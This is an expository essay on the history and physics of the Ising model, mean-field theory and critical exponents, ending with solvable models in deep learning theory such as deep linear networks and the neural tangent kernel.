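The first sum runs over pairs of nearest neighbours and the second over all sites. The positive number J sets the strength of the interaction, and h represents an external magnetic field. Two neighbours that agree contribute −J and two that disagree contribute +J, so agreement lowers the energy. At absolute temperature T, an arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so disagreement becomes more common as the temperature rises.

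Four spins at the corners of a square, with no field, have 16 possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | How many | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 2 | −4J |
| Every neighbouring pair disagrees | 2 | +4J |
| Anything else | 12 | 0 |

The probability that all four agree is therefore

2e^(4J/kT) / [2e^(4J/kT) + 12 + 2e^(−4J/kT)]

The probability that all four spins in a two-by-two lattice align is 90% when kT = J, 30% when kT = 4J, and close to 12.5% at very high temperatures. The change is gradual, as on any finite lattice. A sharp Curie temperature appears only in the limit of infinitely many spins, which is a good approximation for a lump of iron.

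### One dimension too few

Ising (1924), in *Contribution to the Theory of Ferromagnetism*, solved the model for a chain of spins. de Oliveira (2025), in *Origins of the Ising model*, derives the result for the average spin in modern notation:

m = sinh(h/kT) / √(sinh²(h/kT) + e^(−4J/kT))

With the field off (h = 0), m is zero at every temperature above absolute zero, so the chain never becomes a magnet. A break between a run of up spins and a run of down spins raises the energy by 2J however long the runs are, and a long chain has many places for a break. Even at kT = J/2, about one neighbouring pair in 56 has opposite spins, which is enough to destroy any overall direction.

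Ising checked whether his simplifications explained the lack of magnetisation. According to Niss's *Phenomena, Models and Understanding* (2005), he let the atoms point in extra directions, then let second neighbours interact, and the magnetisation still vanished. He also tried three dimensions, but only by assuming that neighbouring chains held together so tightly that whole layers of atoms flipped as one. The crystal then behaved like another chain, and he concluded that the three-dimensional model was not magnetic either. His formula gives a different result if the layers grow without limit before the field goes to zero, because a break between two layers then takes more and more energy.

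Some of his contemporaries doubted this last step, and in 1936 Rudolf Peierls showed that it was wrong. Duminil-Copin (2022), in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*, gives a short version of the argument. Take a large square lattice and fix the spins around its edge to be up. If the spin in the middle is down, a closed loop must separate it from the edge, with spins that disagree across every step of the loop. Flipping everything inside the loop would save 2J per step, so a particular loop of length L has a probability of at most e^(−2JL/kT). There are at most about L × 4^L such loops, so the probability that the middle spin is down is no more than

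Σ L × 4^L × e^(−2JL/kT)

where the sum runs over all lengths. At low temperatures the exponential shrinks faster than the number of loops grows, and the total falls below one half. The middle spin is then more likely to be up than down, however far away the edge is. Even this crude count guarantees a magnet below about kT = 0.74J. In a chain, by contrast, two breaks are enough to enclose an island of any size.

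In 1944 Lars Onsager exactly solved the Ising model on a square lattice with no external magnetic field. Bhattacharjee and Khare give the model's transition temperature as kT = 2.269J in *Fifty Years of the Exact solution of the Two-dimensional Ising Model*. The specific heat, the energy needed to warm the system by one degree, rises to infinity at that temperature. In 1952 Chen Ning Yang published the first full derivation of the magnetisation, which falls to zero as (1 − T/T_c)^(1/8) when the temperature T approaches the transition temperature T_c from below.

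Ising had simplified the magnet so much that it could no longer show magnetism. Adding more spin directions and more interacting neighbours made his negative result look robust, but neither changed the number of dimensions, which was the feature that mattered.

### The "Ising disease"

Peierls's proof did not persuade physicists to take the model seriously as a description of magnets. Peierls wrote in the same paper that the model was only of mathematical interest. John Van Vleck, a leading authority on magnetism, called it "a purely mathematical fiction", and physicists joked about colleagues who caught the "Ising disease". Freeman Dyson admired Yang's 1952 calculation but told Yang that the problem was unimportant.

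Duminil-Copin attributes the neglect partly to Ising's disappointing result. Niss thinks quantum mechanics mattered much more, since Werner Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli both expected some three-dimensional version of Ising's model to magnetise. In Heisenberg's 1928 model, electron spins can point in any direction, while Ising's can point only along one axis. Anyone who ranked models by realism had good reason to prefer Heisenberg's.

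The model's route back to favour was through gases. In 1952 Tsung-Dao Lee and Yang described a "lattice gas", in which each site holds either one atom or none, and showed that it is the Ising model in other words. Let n be 1 for an occupied site and 0 for an empty one, and let neighbouring atoms attract each other with energy −ε. Writing n = (1 + s)/2 gives

−ε nᵢnⱼ = −(ε/4)(1 + sᵢ + sⱼ + sᵢsⱼ)

The last term is Ising's interaction with J = ε/4, and the other terms amount to a constant and a field. A mostly "up" lattice represents a liquid, and a mostly "down" lattice represents a gas. The Curie temperature corresponds to the critical temperature, above which liquid and gas are no longer distinct.

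Atoms in a gas do not sit on a grid, and most physicists in the 1950s preferred Joseph Mayer's model, in which atoms move freely. But Mayer's model was too hard to solve near the critical point. Meanwhile, Cyril Domb's group in London had worked out good approximations for the three-dimensional Ising model, which had no exact solution.

### Critical exponents in real fluids

The comparison between model and gas depends on critical exponents, the powers that describe how fast a quantity vanishes or grows near a critical point. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature as a fraction of it, |T − T_c|/T_c. Just below T_c, the difference in density between liquid and gas follows

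ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ∝ t^β

where β is the exponent for magnetisation in a magnet. If β is 1/3, moving ten times closer to T_c cuts the difference by a factor of about 2.2. With Yang's 1/8 for two dimensions, it would fall by only a quarter.

Niss describes how Michael Fisher, who had worked with Domb, analysed measurements of xenon in 1964 and got β = 0.345 ± 0.015. The best calculations for the three-dimensional lattice gas at the time put β between 0.303 and 0.318, while the standard mean-field theories gave 0.5. Alexander Voronel' and his colleagues in Moscow had also found that the specific heat of argon climbs steeply at the critical point, apparently towards infinity. The lattice gas fitted this result well, but the mean-field theories predicted a finite jump.

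The table sets the fluid data of the time beside exact values for the two-dimensional model and modern numerical values for the three-dimensional one.

| Quantity near the critical point | Two dimensions | Three dimensions | Fluids, by 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density difference, t^β | β = 0.125 | 0.326 | 0.345 ± 0.015 (xenon) |
| Compressibility, t^(−γ) | γ = 1.75 | 1.237 | above 1.1 (xenon) |
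| Specific heat, t^(−α) | α = 0 (logarithm) | 0.110 | logarithm or small α (argon) |
| Pressure change at T_c, (density change)^δ | δ = 15 | 4.79 | about 4.2 |

Niss argues that this agreement changed physicists' minds. They still thought the model unrealistic, and Fisher himself ranked it as less realistic than Mayer's and Heisenberg's. Yang later partly credited new theoretical ideas about exponents, and the historian Stephen Brush credited a mathematical technique introduced in 1961. Niss replies that reliable calculations existed before 1961 but hardly anyone had compared them with experiments, and that the theoretical ideas came too late or drew support from the model rather than supporting it. His case is fairly convincing on timing, although it rests on a few papers and recollections.

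The agreement was far from perfect, with a gap of about 0.025 in β. Fisher mistakenly thought the gap was probably real and due to the model's artificial grid. In 1976 Robert Hocken and Michael Moldover measured xenon, carbon dioxide and sulfur hexafluoride much closer to their critical points and found β between about 0.32 and 0.33. Calculations for the model settled at 0.326.

An earlier match turned out to be a coincidence. In 1961 Michael Buckingham and William Fairbank pointed out that the specific heat of liquid helium seemed to rise logarithmically to infinity at the transition to a frictionless superfluid, as it does in Onsager's solution. But Onsager's solution is for a two-dimensional lattice, and they were studying three-dimensional helium. A later experiment on the Space Shuttle found that helium's specific-heat exponent, α, is slightly below zero, so the peak is very sharp but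 finite. The curves had looked alike because both exponents are close to zero.

### What systems in one class share

Universality is the fact that physically different systems can have the same critical exponents. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. A system's class depends mainly on its number of dimensions, whether its forces are short-range, and the symmetry of whatever is becoming ordered. Xenon, carbon dioxide and brass are all in the class of the three-dimensional Ising model, because each settles into one of two states, such as dense or dilute.

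The Ising model fits ordinary iron and nickel less well. Their spins can point in any direction, as in Heisenberg's model, for which β is about 0.37. So George Benedek was right to conclude in 1966 that the Ising model was inadequate for real ferromagnets, although it was working well for gases. Restricting nickel's spins to one axis changes the exponents, while putting xenon on a grid does not, even though it looks just as drastic.

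Some omissions that sound fundamental don't matter either. In 1991 de Oliveira studied a model that has two states and neighbour interactions but never reaches thermal equilibrium, so the usual formula for probabilities does not apply. The model had the same critical exponents as the Ising model.

### Group, rescale, repeat

Physicists had noticed universality before they could explain it. The explanation came from the renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s from an idea of Leo Kadanoff's. It is a procedure for looking at a system from farther and farther away:

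1. Divide the lattice into small blocks, for example cubes of eight spins.
2. Replace each block with a single spin, such as the majority sign, and work out the energy formula that gives these new spins the right probabilities.
3. Shrink the picture so that the new spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Do the same again with the new formula.

For Ising's chain this is easy to do exactly, by removing every second spin. Write K for J/kT. Adding up the two possibilities for a removed spin gives its neighbours a relative weight of cosh(2K) if they agree and 1 if they disagree. A direct interaction of strength K′ would give e^(2K′) to 1, so

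K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

The interaction falls from K = 1 to 0.66, then 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. At large enough scales, any chain above absolute zero behaves like a row of unrelated spins, which reproduces Ising's result.

In two or three dimensions, the second step also creates new interactions between second neighbours and among groups of spins, so physicists must track a list of interaction strengths and usually approximate. Above T_c the interactions fade, as in the chain. Below T_c they grow until the spins are almost all aligned. Exactly at T_c, the list approaches a fixed point, a set of values that the procedure leaves unchanged. Systems that start with different lists can end up at the same fixed point, and those that do are in the same universality class.

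What happens close to the fixed point determines the exponents. Suppose that enlarging the blocks by a factor b multiplies t by b^y and a small field by b^x. In d dimensions the magnetisation then satisfies

m(t) = b^(x−d) m(b^y t)

Choosing b so that b^y t = 1 gives m ∝ t^((d−x)/y), so β = (d − x)/y. In two dimensions, x is 15/8 and y is 1, so β is 1/8, as Yang found. In three dimensions, x is about 2.482 and y is about 1.587, so β is about 0.326.

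The same calculation gives the rate at which details fade. In the three-dimensional Ising class, each doubling of scale multiplies t by about 3 and shrinks the slowest-fading irrelevant detail to about 56% of its size. Ten doublings multiply t by about 60,000 and leave 0.3% of that detail. But a system that starts far from T_c reaches large t after only a few doublings, before the details have faded. This is the usual explanation for values such as Fisher's 0.345, which came from data over a fairly wide range of temperatures.

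### What the model cannot predict

The critical temperature is not universal. It is about 17 °C for xenon and −122 °C for argon, and Duminil-Copin gives Curie temperatures from just over 100 °C for certain alloys to 770 °C for iron. It differs even within the Ising model, with kT = 2.27J on a square lattice and 3.64J on a triangular one, although β = 1/8 on both. The model does not give xenon's critical point. An experimenter has to measure the critical temperature and density, and the constant that multiplies t^β, before using the model's exponent to predict a density.

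In Fisher's comparison with argon, the lattice gas matched the slope of the specific heat curve well below T_c, but it got the height wrong by more than the errors in theory and experiment could explain, which he called "a real deficiency of the model". The grid also describes closely packed atoms poorly, and the energy formula alone does not determine how fast anything moves, so the model cannot predict a fluid's viscosity and would be of almost no use to an engineer designing a xenon tank.

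### Does a minimal model explain anything?

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that minimal models can explain the behaviour of real systems without representing them accurately. They think the main question is why a system's other features don't matter, and that the usual view, on which a model explains by sharing the right features with its target, leaves this question out. Physicists answer it for critical phenomena by using the renormalisation group to show that the model and the target flow to the same fixed point. Batterman and Rice's main example is a computer model of particles hopping on a hexagonal grid, which reproduces the way a real fluid flows through a pipe. In *Universality and RG Explanations* (2017), Batterman adds that universality is a kind of stability when details change, and that this stability itself needs explaining.

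Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, makes three objections to the new account. First, if the Ising model explains xenon because both are in the same class, then xenon should equally explain the Ising model, which no physicist would say. Second, belonging to the same class seems to be just another common feature, so the new account may be no different from the old one. Third, an explanation can be good without explaining its premises. For example, a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry.

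McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is why many different systems, including the model itself, behave alike. On this view, neither the model nor xenon explains the other. McKenna also holds that until someone has shown why the details are irrelevant, a match between model and target might be a coincidence, and nobody knows how far they can rely on it.

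This answers the first objection but weakens the original claim, because the explanation now comes from the argument about details, and the minimal model is mainly a convenient member of the class. Lange's third objection also still partly holds. If a physicist asks only why xenon has a β of 0.326 and not 0.125, "because it is three-dimensional" is a reasonable start, whether or not the physicist can derive the whole class. In *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018) find Batterman's account unconvincing and prefer to treat explanation as showing what a result depends on. On that approach, the fact that changing the dimension changes β matters as much as the fact that changing the lattice does not.

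Both sides of this dispute accept the physics, and a physicist would calculate the same exponents whichever side is right. The dispute matters more when researchers have a stand-in that matches its target but cannot use the renormalisation group to explain why. On Batterman and Rice's view, these researchers should focus on showing which differences are irrelevant, either by argument or by changing details and checking whether the result changes. Making the stand-in more like the target would be less useful. Saatsi and Reutlinger's approach would also have them look for changes that do alter the result. Ising missed one such change because he never properly varied the dimension.

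In 1964, Fisher guessed correctly that only the "grosser features" of the model mattered, above all its dimension and the short range of its forces. But without a theory, he could not tell which of the remaining discrepancies came from the model and which from the data, and he blamed the grid for a gap in β that better measurements later closed.

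## Mean-field theory and its wrong critical exponents

Fisher worried that the lattice gas's value of β differed by about 0.025 from the one he had found for xenon. Mean-field theory, the standard account of critical points since the 1870s, gave β = 0.5, an error about six times as large. This approximation assumes that each part of a system responds only to the average of the others, much as Hartree had each electron respond to the averaged charge of the rest. The averaging caused a 1.4% error in helium's total energy, but near a critical point it gives the wrong power law.

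### Replacing the neighbours with an average

A single spin in a magnetic field h has energy −h when it points up and +h when it points down. Weighting the two states by their probabilities gives its average value:

m = (e^(h/kT) − e^(−h/kT)) / (e^(h/kT) + e^(−h/kT)) = tanh(h/kT)

In the Ising model, a spin's neighbours act on it like an extra field, equal to J times the sum of their values. That sum keeps changing as the neighbours flip. In 1907 Pierre Weiss ignored the changes and put in the average. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, translates this step into Ising's terms. If each spin has z neighbours and all spins are alike, every neighbour has the same average m, so with no external field

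m = tanh(zJm/kT)

The magnetisation m appears on both sides of the equation because each spin helps to produce the field that aligns it. One solution is always m = 0. For small m, the right-hand side is about (zJ/kT)m, so it rises above m when zJ/kT is greater than 1. Because the right-hand side never exceeds 1, it must equal m again at some positive value, which gives a second solution, with a mirror image at −m. The material is therefore a magnet below the temperature T_c given by kT_c = zJ. At half that temperature, the equation becomes m = tanh(2m), and m is about 0.96.

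Close to T_c, m is small, and tanh x is approximately x − x³/3. This gives

m = (T_c/T)m − ⅓(T_c/T)³m³

Dividing by m and writing t for (T_c − T)/T_c leaves, to a good approximation,

m² = 3t, or m = √(3t)

So β is 1/2 for any lattice in any number of dimensions. The same expansion gives other exponents. At T_c the terms in m cancel, and a small field h produces m³ = 3h/(kT_c), so δ is 3. Just above T_c, m is h/[k(T − T_c)]. The susceptibility, the magnetisation per unit of field, therefore grows as 1/t, so γ is 1.

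### How wrong the numbers are

Two more exponents, ν and η, describe how far one spin's influence reaches. The correlation length ξ is roughly the distance over which spins tend to align, and it grows as t^(−ν). At T_c the tendency to align falls with distance r as 1/r^(d−2+η), where d is the number of dimensions.

| Quantity | Mean-field | Two dimensions, exact | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
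| Magnetisation, t^β | β = 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.326 |
| Susceptibility, t^(−γ) | γ = 1 | 7/4 | 1.237 |
| Magnetisation at T_c, h^(1/δ) | δ = 3 | 15 | 4.79 |
| Specific heat, t^(−α) | α = 0 (finite jump) | 0 (logarithm) | 0.110 |
| Correlation length, t^(−ν) | ν = 1/2 | 1 | 0.630 |
| Correlation at T_c, 1/r^(d−2+η) | η = 0 | 1/4 | 0.036 |

*Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) gives the three-dimensional values of ν as 0.62997097 and η as 0.036297612. Its method, the conformal bootstrap, rules out values that would conflict with the symmetries of a critical point until only a tiny range remains. The other four exponents follow from scaling relations that Duminil-Copin lists, such as β = ν(d − 2 + η)/2. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) still relied on these numerical results because nobody had exact formulas for the correlations among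 four points in three dimensions.

A wrong exponent can mean a large error in the magnetisation. The exact formula for the square lattice is

m = (1 − sinh(2J/kT)^(−4))^(1/8)

At 1% below the critical temperature this gives 0.69. Mean-field theory, at 1% below its own critical temperature, gives 0.17.

The critical temperatures are wrong too, though by less as the number of neighbours rises.

| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field kT_c/J | Correct kT_c/J |
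|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.27 |
| Simple cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.51 |

The triangular lattice also has six neighbours per spin, so mean-field theory gives it the same critical temperature as the cubic lattice. The correct value for the triangular lattice is 3.64. The number of neighbours is the only property of the lattice in the mean-field equation, so the prediction doesn't depend on whether the lattice is two-dimensional or three-dimensional.

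Mean-field theory does worst on the chain, where it predicts a transition that Ising had proved does not exist. Breaks in the alignment of the spins destroy the order in a chain, but the averaged equation leaves them out. The equation would even predict a sharp transition for two spins joined by a single bond, and Kadanoff calls this kind of prediction "a grave failure".

### What the average hides

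On a square lattice exactly at T_c, the field from a spin's four neighbours is zero on average but usually nonzero at any given moment. Even if the neighbours pointed up or down independently, their sum would be nonzero in 10 of the 16 possible arrangements. Because nearby spins tend to align, large imbalances are more common than they would be if the neighbours were independent.

Swings in the field make it less effective at aligning spins. If h/kT is steady at 1, the average spin is tanh(1), or 0.76. If h/kT instead spends half its time at 0 and half at 2, its average is still 1, but the average spin is only 0.48, because doubling the field adds less alignment than removing it takes away. Mean-field theory treats the second case as if it were the first, so it overestimates both the order and the critical temperature.

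Far from the critical point, fluctuations are local and cause only modest errors in mean-field theory. Closer to it, spins are correlated over longer distances, and whole patches of the material fluctuate together. In a fluid, these patches are denser or thinner than average, and near the critical point they scatter so much light that a clear fluid turns milky. Marian Smoluchowski and Albert Einstein explained this effect, called critical opalescence, in 1908 and 1910. In an infinite system, the correlation length grows without limit as t approaches zero, so there is no scale at which a spin's surroundings average out.

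### The Ginzburg criterion

In 1959 and 1960 Arkady Levanyuk and Vitaly Ginzburg worked out how to estimate where mean-field theory becomes unreliable. Their test is whether the magnetisation of a block of material one correlation length across fluctuates by more than its average value.

A block of side ξ, measured in lattice spacings, contains ξ^d spins. Statistical mechanics relates fluctuations to susceptibility, and the mean square fluctuation of the block's magnetisation per spin is roughly kT times the susceptibility, divided by ξ^d. Mean-field theory supplies everything else. The susceptibility grows as 1/t, m² is proportional to t, and ξ is about R/√t, where R is the range of the interaction in lattice spacings. Leaving out constants,

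(fluctuation)² / m² ≈ t^((d−4)/2) / R^d

In three dimensions this is 1/(R³√t), which grows without limit as t shrinks, so near the critical point the theory contradicts its own assumption that fluctuations are small. In five dimensions it is √t/R⁵, which goes to zero, so the theory becomes more reliable as the system approaches T_c. A block of a given width contains far more spins in five dimensions than in three, so their fluctuations largely cancel.

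The borderline dimension, four, is called the upper critical dimension. There the mean-field powers are correct except for slowly varying logarithmic factors. The scaling relation dν = 2 − α also gives four, since the mean-field values ν = 1/2 and α = 0 satisfy it only when d = 4.

Above four dimensions, mean-field theory gives the correct critical exponents but not the correct critical temperature. Each spin on a five-dimensional cubic lattice has ten neighbours, so the mean-field value of kT_c/J is 10, while the correct value is about 8.8.

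Nobody can build a five-dimensional magnet, but the R in the formula offers another way for the theory to succeed. In three dimensions the trouble starts when t falls below roughly 1/R⁶. If spins interact only with their nearest neighbours, R is about 1 and the estimate gives no safe region near T_c. If they interact over ten lattice spacings, the theory should hold until t is about one millionth, which most experiments would never reach. (Letting every part interact weakly with infinitely many others makes the averaging exact, and infinitely wide neural networks are solvable for a similar reason.)

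Conventional superconductors come close to this ideal. Their electrons form pairs much larger than the distance between electrons, so each pair overlaps a great many others. According to Kadanoff's *Theories of Matter* (2010), mean-field theory works well for these materials except extremely close to the critical point, but not for the high-temperature superconductors that Georg Bednorz and Alexander Müller discovered in 1986.

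Unusually, the criterion uses a theory's own predictions to find where the theory fails. Physicists had the ingredients for it by 1937, and data that contradicted the theory had been available for much longer.

### Sixty years of contrary data

Johannes van der Waals published the first mean-field theory in 1873, for fluids. He started from the ideal gas law and made two corrections:

p = NkT/(V − Nb) − a(N/V)²

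Here b is the volume from which each molecule excludes the others, and the last term represents the average attraction between molecules. With a refinement by James Clerk Maxwell, the equation predicts that the difference between the liquid and gas densities shrinks as the square root of t. Van der Waals knew that Thomas Andrews's measurements on carbon dioxide fitted a power of about one third much better.

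Jules-Émile Verschaffelt, a physicist in Leiden, examined the discrepancy carefully. In *Measurements on capillary ascension of liquefied carbonic acid near the critical temperature*, he used Émile Amagat's densities for carbon dioxide and obtained an exponent of 0.367 over most of the range. Within about a degree of the critical point, the exponent rose to 0.521, apparently as van der Waals's theory required. *Critical phenomena* (Berche, Henkel and Kenna, 2009) dates these results to 1896.

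He then realised that the agreement was worthless. Amagat had read those last densities off a smooth curve drawn through his other points instead of measuring them. Any curve that rounds off smoothly at the top looks like a parabola there, and the width of a parabola grows as the square root of the distance from its top, so the exponent 1/2 came from the way Amagat had drawn the curve.

Verschaffelt (1900), in *On the critical isothermal line and the densities of saturated vapour*, used Sydney Young's measurements of isopentane, which needed no interpolation. As the temperature rose from 7.8 to 0.4 degrees below the critical point, the density difference between liquid and vapour fell by a factor of 2.8, whereas a square-root law would give 4.4. The best-fitting exponent was 0.3434, with no sign of a rise towards 1/2. He found a δ of 4.26, whereas van der Waals's equation gives 3. He suspected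 that some different principle lay behind his formulas but could not find it.

The results had little effect. *Theories of Matter* attributes this mainly to the lack of an alternative, since no theory or model before the Second World War gave an exponent other than 1/2. It cites Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists keep an old theory, despite contrary evidence, until they have a replacement.

The theory also explained how a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable, and why the phase diagrams of different fluids look alike once temperature, pressure and density are expressed as fractions of their critical values. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used this similarity to plan the first liquefaction of helium. These successes did not depend on β, but they made it natural to treat the wrong exponent as a small inaccuracy in a basically sound theory.

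Mean-field theories of alloys, magnets and other systems then multiplied, and they all gave 1/2. In 1937 Lev Landau showed why. Near the critical point he wrote the free energy, the quantity that a system in equilibrium minimises, as a smooth function of the magnetisation:

F = −A t m² + B m⁴

with A and B positive. It is lowest when m² = At/2B, so m goes as √t for any system with this symmetry. The agreement among the theories was therefore weak evidence, because they shared the assumption of smoothness, as did Amagat's curve. Landau's expansion should have worked best where m is small, close to the critical point, and that was where the data contradicted it.

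Edward Guggenheim came close to separating what was right in the old theory from what was wrong. In 1945 he plotted the densities of seven fluids on the same reduced scale and found that they fell near one curve, which *Law of corresponding states* gives as

(ρ_liquid − ρ_gas)/ρ_critical = (7/2) t^(1/3)

At 1% below the critical temperature, the densities of the liquid and gas differ by about 75% of the critical density, whereas van der Waals's equation gives 40%. Guggenheim concluded that the similarity between fluids was real but the equation was of little or no value. According to *Theories of Matter*, though, he was not ready to see the critical region as special.

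### An exact solution and better thermometers

Onsager's solution had appeared the year before. It and the mean-field equation described the same lattice with the same energy formula, so neither experimental error nor uncertainty about the atoms' behavior could explain their differences. The error had to come from mean-field theory's averaging. Yet Duminil-Copin writes that physicists in the 1940s and 1950s saw these results as a mathematical curiosity, and a defender of mean-field theory could still hope that it was correct in three dimensions.

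The solution was most useful as a test for other methods. Domb's group in London calculated the first terms of series for the magnetisation and other quantities, then estimated the exponents from the pattern of the terms. Their estimates in two dimensions agreed closely with the exact exponents, which was good reason to trust their estimates in three dimensions. Those also disagreed with mean-field theory, and they roughly matched the exponents of real fluids and magnets.

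Measurements of heat capacity, such as those of Voronel' on argon, made the case against mean-field theory harder to dismiss. Defenders of β = 1/2 could argue that measurements had not come close enough to the critical point, but a steep peak in the heat capacity is easy to tell from the finite jump that mean-field theory predicts. Michael Moldover and William Little found such peaks at the critical points of both helium-3 and helium-4. In 1965 a conference at the US National Bureau of Standards brought the experimenters and theorists together, and the critical region became a subject in its own right.

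Later experiments got closer still. Physics Today (1977) described one in which light passed through a fluid in a cell inside a seven-layered thermostat. The light formed a pattern that showed how the fluid's density varied with height. The measured exponents were near those of the Ising model, and data from helium-3, helium-4, xenon, carbon dioxide and water fell on one curve after rescaling.

That variation with height eventually interferes with measurement, because a fluid near its critical point is so compressible that its own weight squeezes the bottom of the sample, and only a thin layer is ever at the critical density. Experimenters therefore took sulfur hexafluoride into orbit on a Spacelab mission. Berche and colleagues report that the experimenters measured α as 0.11 ± 0.03, in agreement with the three-dimensional Ising model.

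## Solvable networks in deep learning theory

Onsager's exact solution let physicists test their approximate methods on a case where they knew the answer. Deep learning theorists have a few networks whose training they can solve exactly. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors list these networks as the first of five lines of evidence in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A table in the paper lists deep linear networks and kernel regression alongside the hydrogen atom and the Ising model. The other four lines of evidence are limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, methods for separating the effects of different training settings, and behaviour that many networks share.

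Real networks are nonlinear in both their inputs and their parameters. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each of the two main solvable models drops one of these nonlinearities, and that nobody has a general solvable model that keeps both. They also acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict how fast a realistic network's loss will fall as researchers scale it up. They expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time, and hope for useful theories of the parts before then.

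### A network without its bends

In an ordinary network, each unit passes its weighted sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A deep linear network omits this step, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. With two layers, the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. Since W₂W₁ is itself a matrix, a two-layer network can't compute anything that a single layer can't, but it learns differently.

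Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, broke the task into modes. A mode pairs a pattern in the inputs with a pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, each mode develops on its own. Let a be the mode's weight into the hidden layer and b its weight out of it. Training with very small steps gives

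τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where τ is larger when the steps are smaller. Each weight grows quickly only once the other is large. If the two start equal, their product u = ab follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

This is also the standard equation for a population growing towards a fixed limit. Starting from u₀, its solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀)

The curve is S-shaped. It stays close to zero for a while, rises steeply and levels off at s. The network has half learned the mode at

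t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1)

so the time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s. Take two modes with strengths 4 and 1, and let τ be 1 and u₀ one millionth.

| Share of the mode learned | Strength 4 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | t = 1.63 | t = 5.81 |
| 50% | t = 1.90 | t = 6.91 |
| 90% | t = 2.17 | t = 8.01 |

The network learns the stronger mode about 3.6 times sooner. The logarithm keeps this ratio below 4, but the ratio approaches 4 as the initial weights get smaller. The loss stays on a plateau between about t = 2.2 and t = 5.8.

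With only one layer, the equation would be τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode starting from zero would be half learned at t = 0.69, whatever its strength. So the plateau and the order of learning both come from the extra layer. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) accordingly treats deep linear networks as a model of how depth in particular affects learning.

Ordinary networks also plateau and then improve suddenly, and they often learn simpler functions before more complex ones. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network's learning curves were close to the formula when they trained it on an artificial task, in which 32 items got their 1,000 features from a branching tree. They cautioned that the match probably depends on the task.

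A deep linear network cannot learn some very simple functions. Suppose the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In a linear network, the output for (1, 1) is the sum of the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a network that gets those two right outputs 2 for (1, 1) instead of 0. Kunin told Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, that he would not suggest training linear networks for practical use.

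As a starting point for understanding real networks, the deep linear network meets two of the three conditions that made hydrogen useful. It follows the same training rule as real networks, and theorists know that it leaves out the nonlinear activation functions. But they have no general way to calculate what those functions add, as physicists did with the series of corrections that brought helium's calculated energy to the measured value. What a network learns also depends on its data, and nobody has a formula for human writing comparable to the one-line formula for the forces in an atom.

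### The kernel limit

The second solvable model keeps the bends but assumes that the parameters θ stay close to their initial values θ₀. The output is then approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where ∇f lists how much the output changes with each parameter. The output can still depend on the input x in a complicated way, but it is linear in θ, so training is a form of linear regression. Everything depends on the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

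K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

which measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output for x. In this approximation K never changes, so theorists can solve for the trained network and predict its error on new data. This is kernel regression.

Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that very wide networks can behave this way. Consider a network that adds up the contributions of n hidden units and divides by √n. To change the output by 1, each unit only has to change by about 1/√n, because

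n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1

With 10,000 units, each changes by about 0.01. In the limit of infinite width, training does not change how the units respond to any input.

This rules out feature learning, the change of a network's internal representations to fit the data. A unit that initially responds to a random mixture of pixels cannot become a whisker detector. The network can only learn how to combine the random responses it already has. In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) concludes that the infinite-width network stops being useful as a toy model at this point. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), however, argues that features do evolve in this limit under another definition.

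The kernel limit is still useful. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites evidence that fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further, is close to linear. In *Post-Workshop Report on Science meets Engineering in Deep Learning NeurIPS 2019, Vancouver*, Sagun, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020) argued that the limit might lead to the next discovery even if it was unrealistic.

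### "Mean-field" networks do learn features

If the network divides by n instead of √n, each unit must change by about 1 to change the output by 1, however wide the network is. The features therefore change during training, even at infinite width.

Theorists call such networks "mean-field" because they can describe the units as a population without tracking each one. The name is confusing for anyone who knows the mean-field theory of magnets, which is the cruder approximation and gives the wrong critical exponents. In deep learning, "mean-field" usually refers to the infinite-width limit in which networks learn features, and the kernel limit is the cruder of the two.

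Finite networks can behave either way. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and others in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions the three units used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, but the loss still fell.

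Most theorists now prefer the limit with feature learning, though it is much harder to study. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) teaches the kernel first, as a simplification, and then changes the scaling to fix the kernel's "central deficiency". This second scaling is also the basis of a method for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones.

### A wrong exponent?

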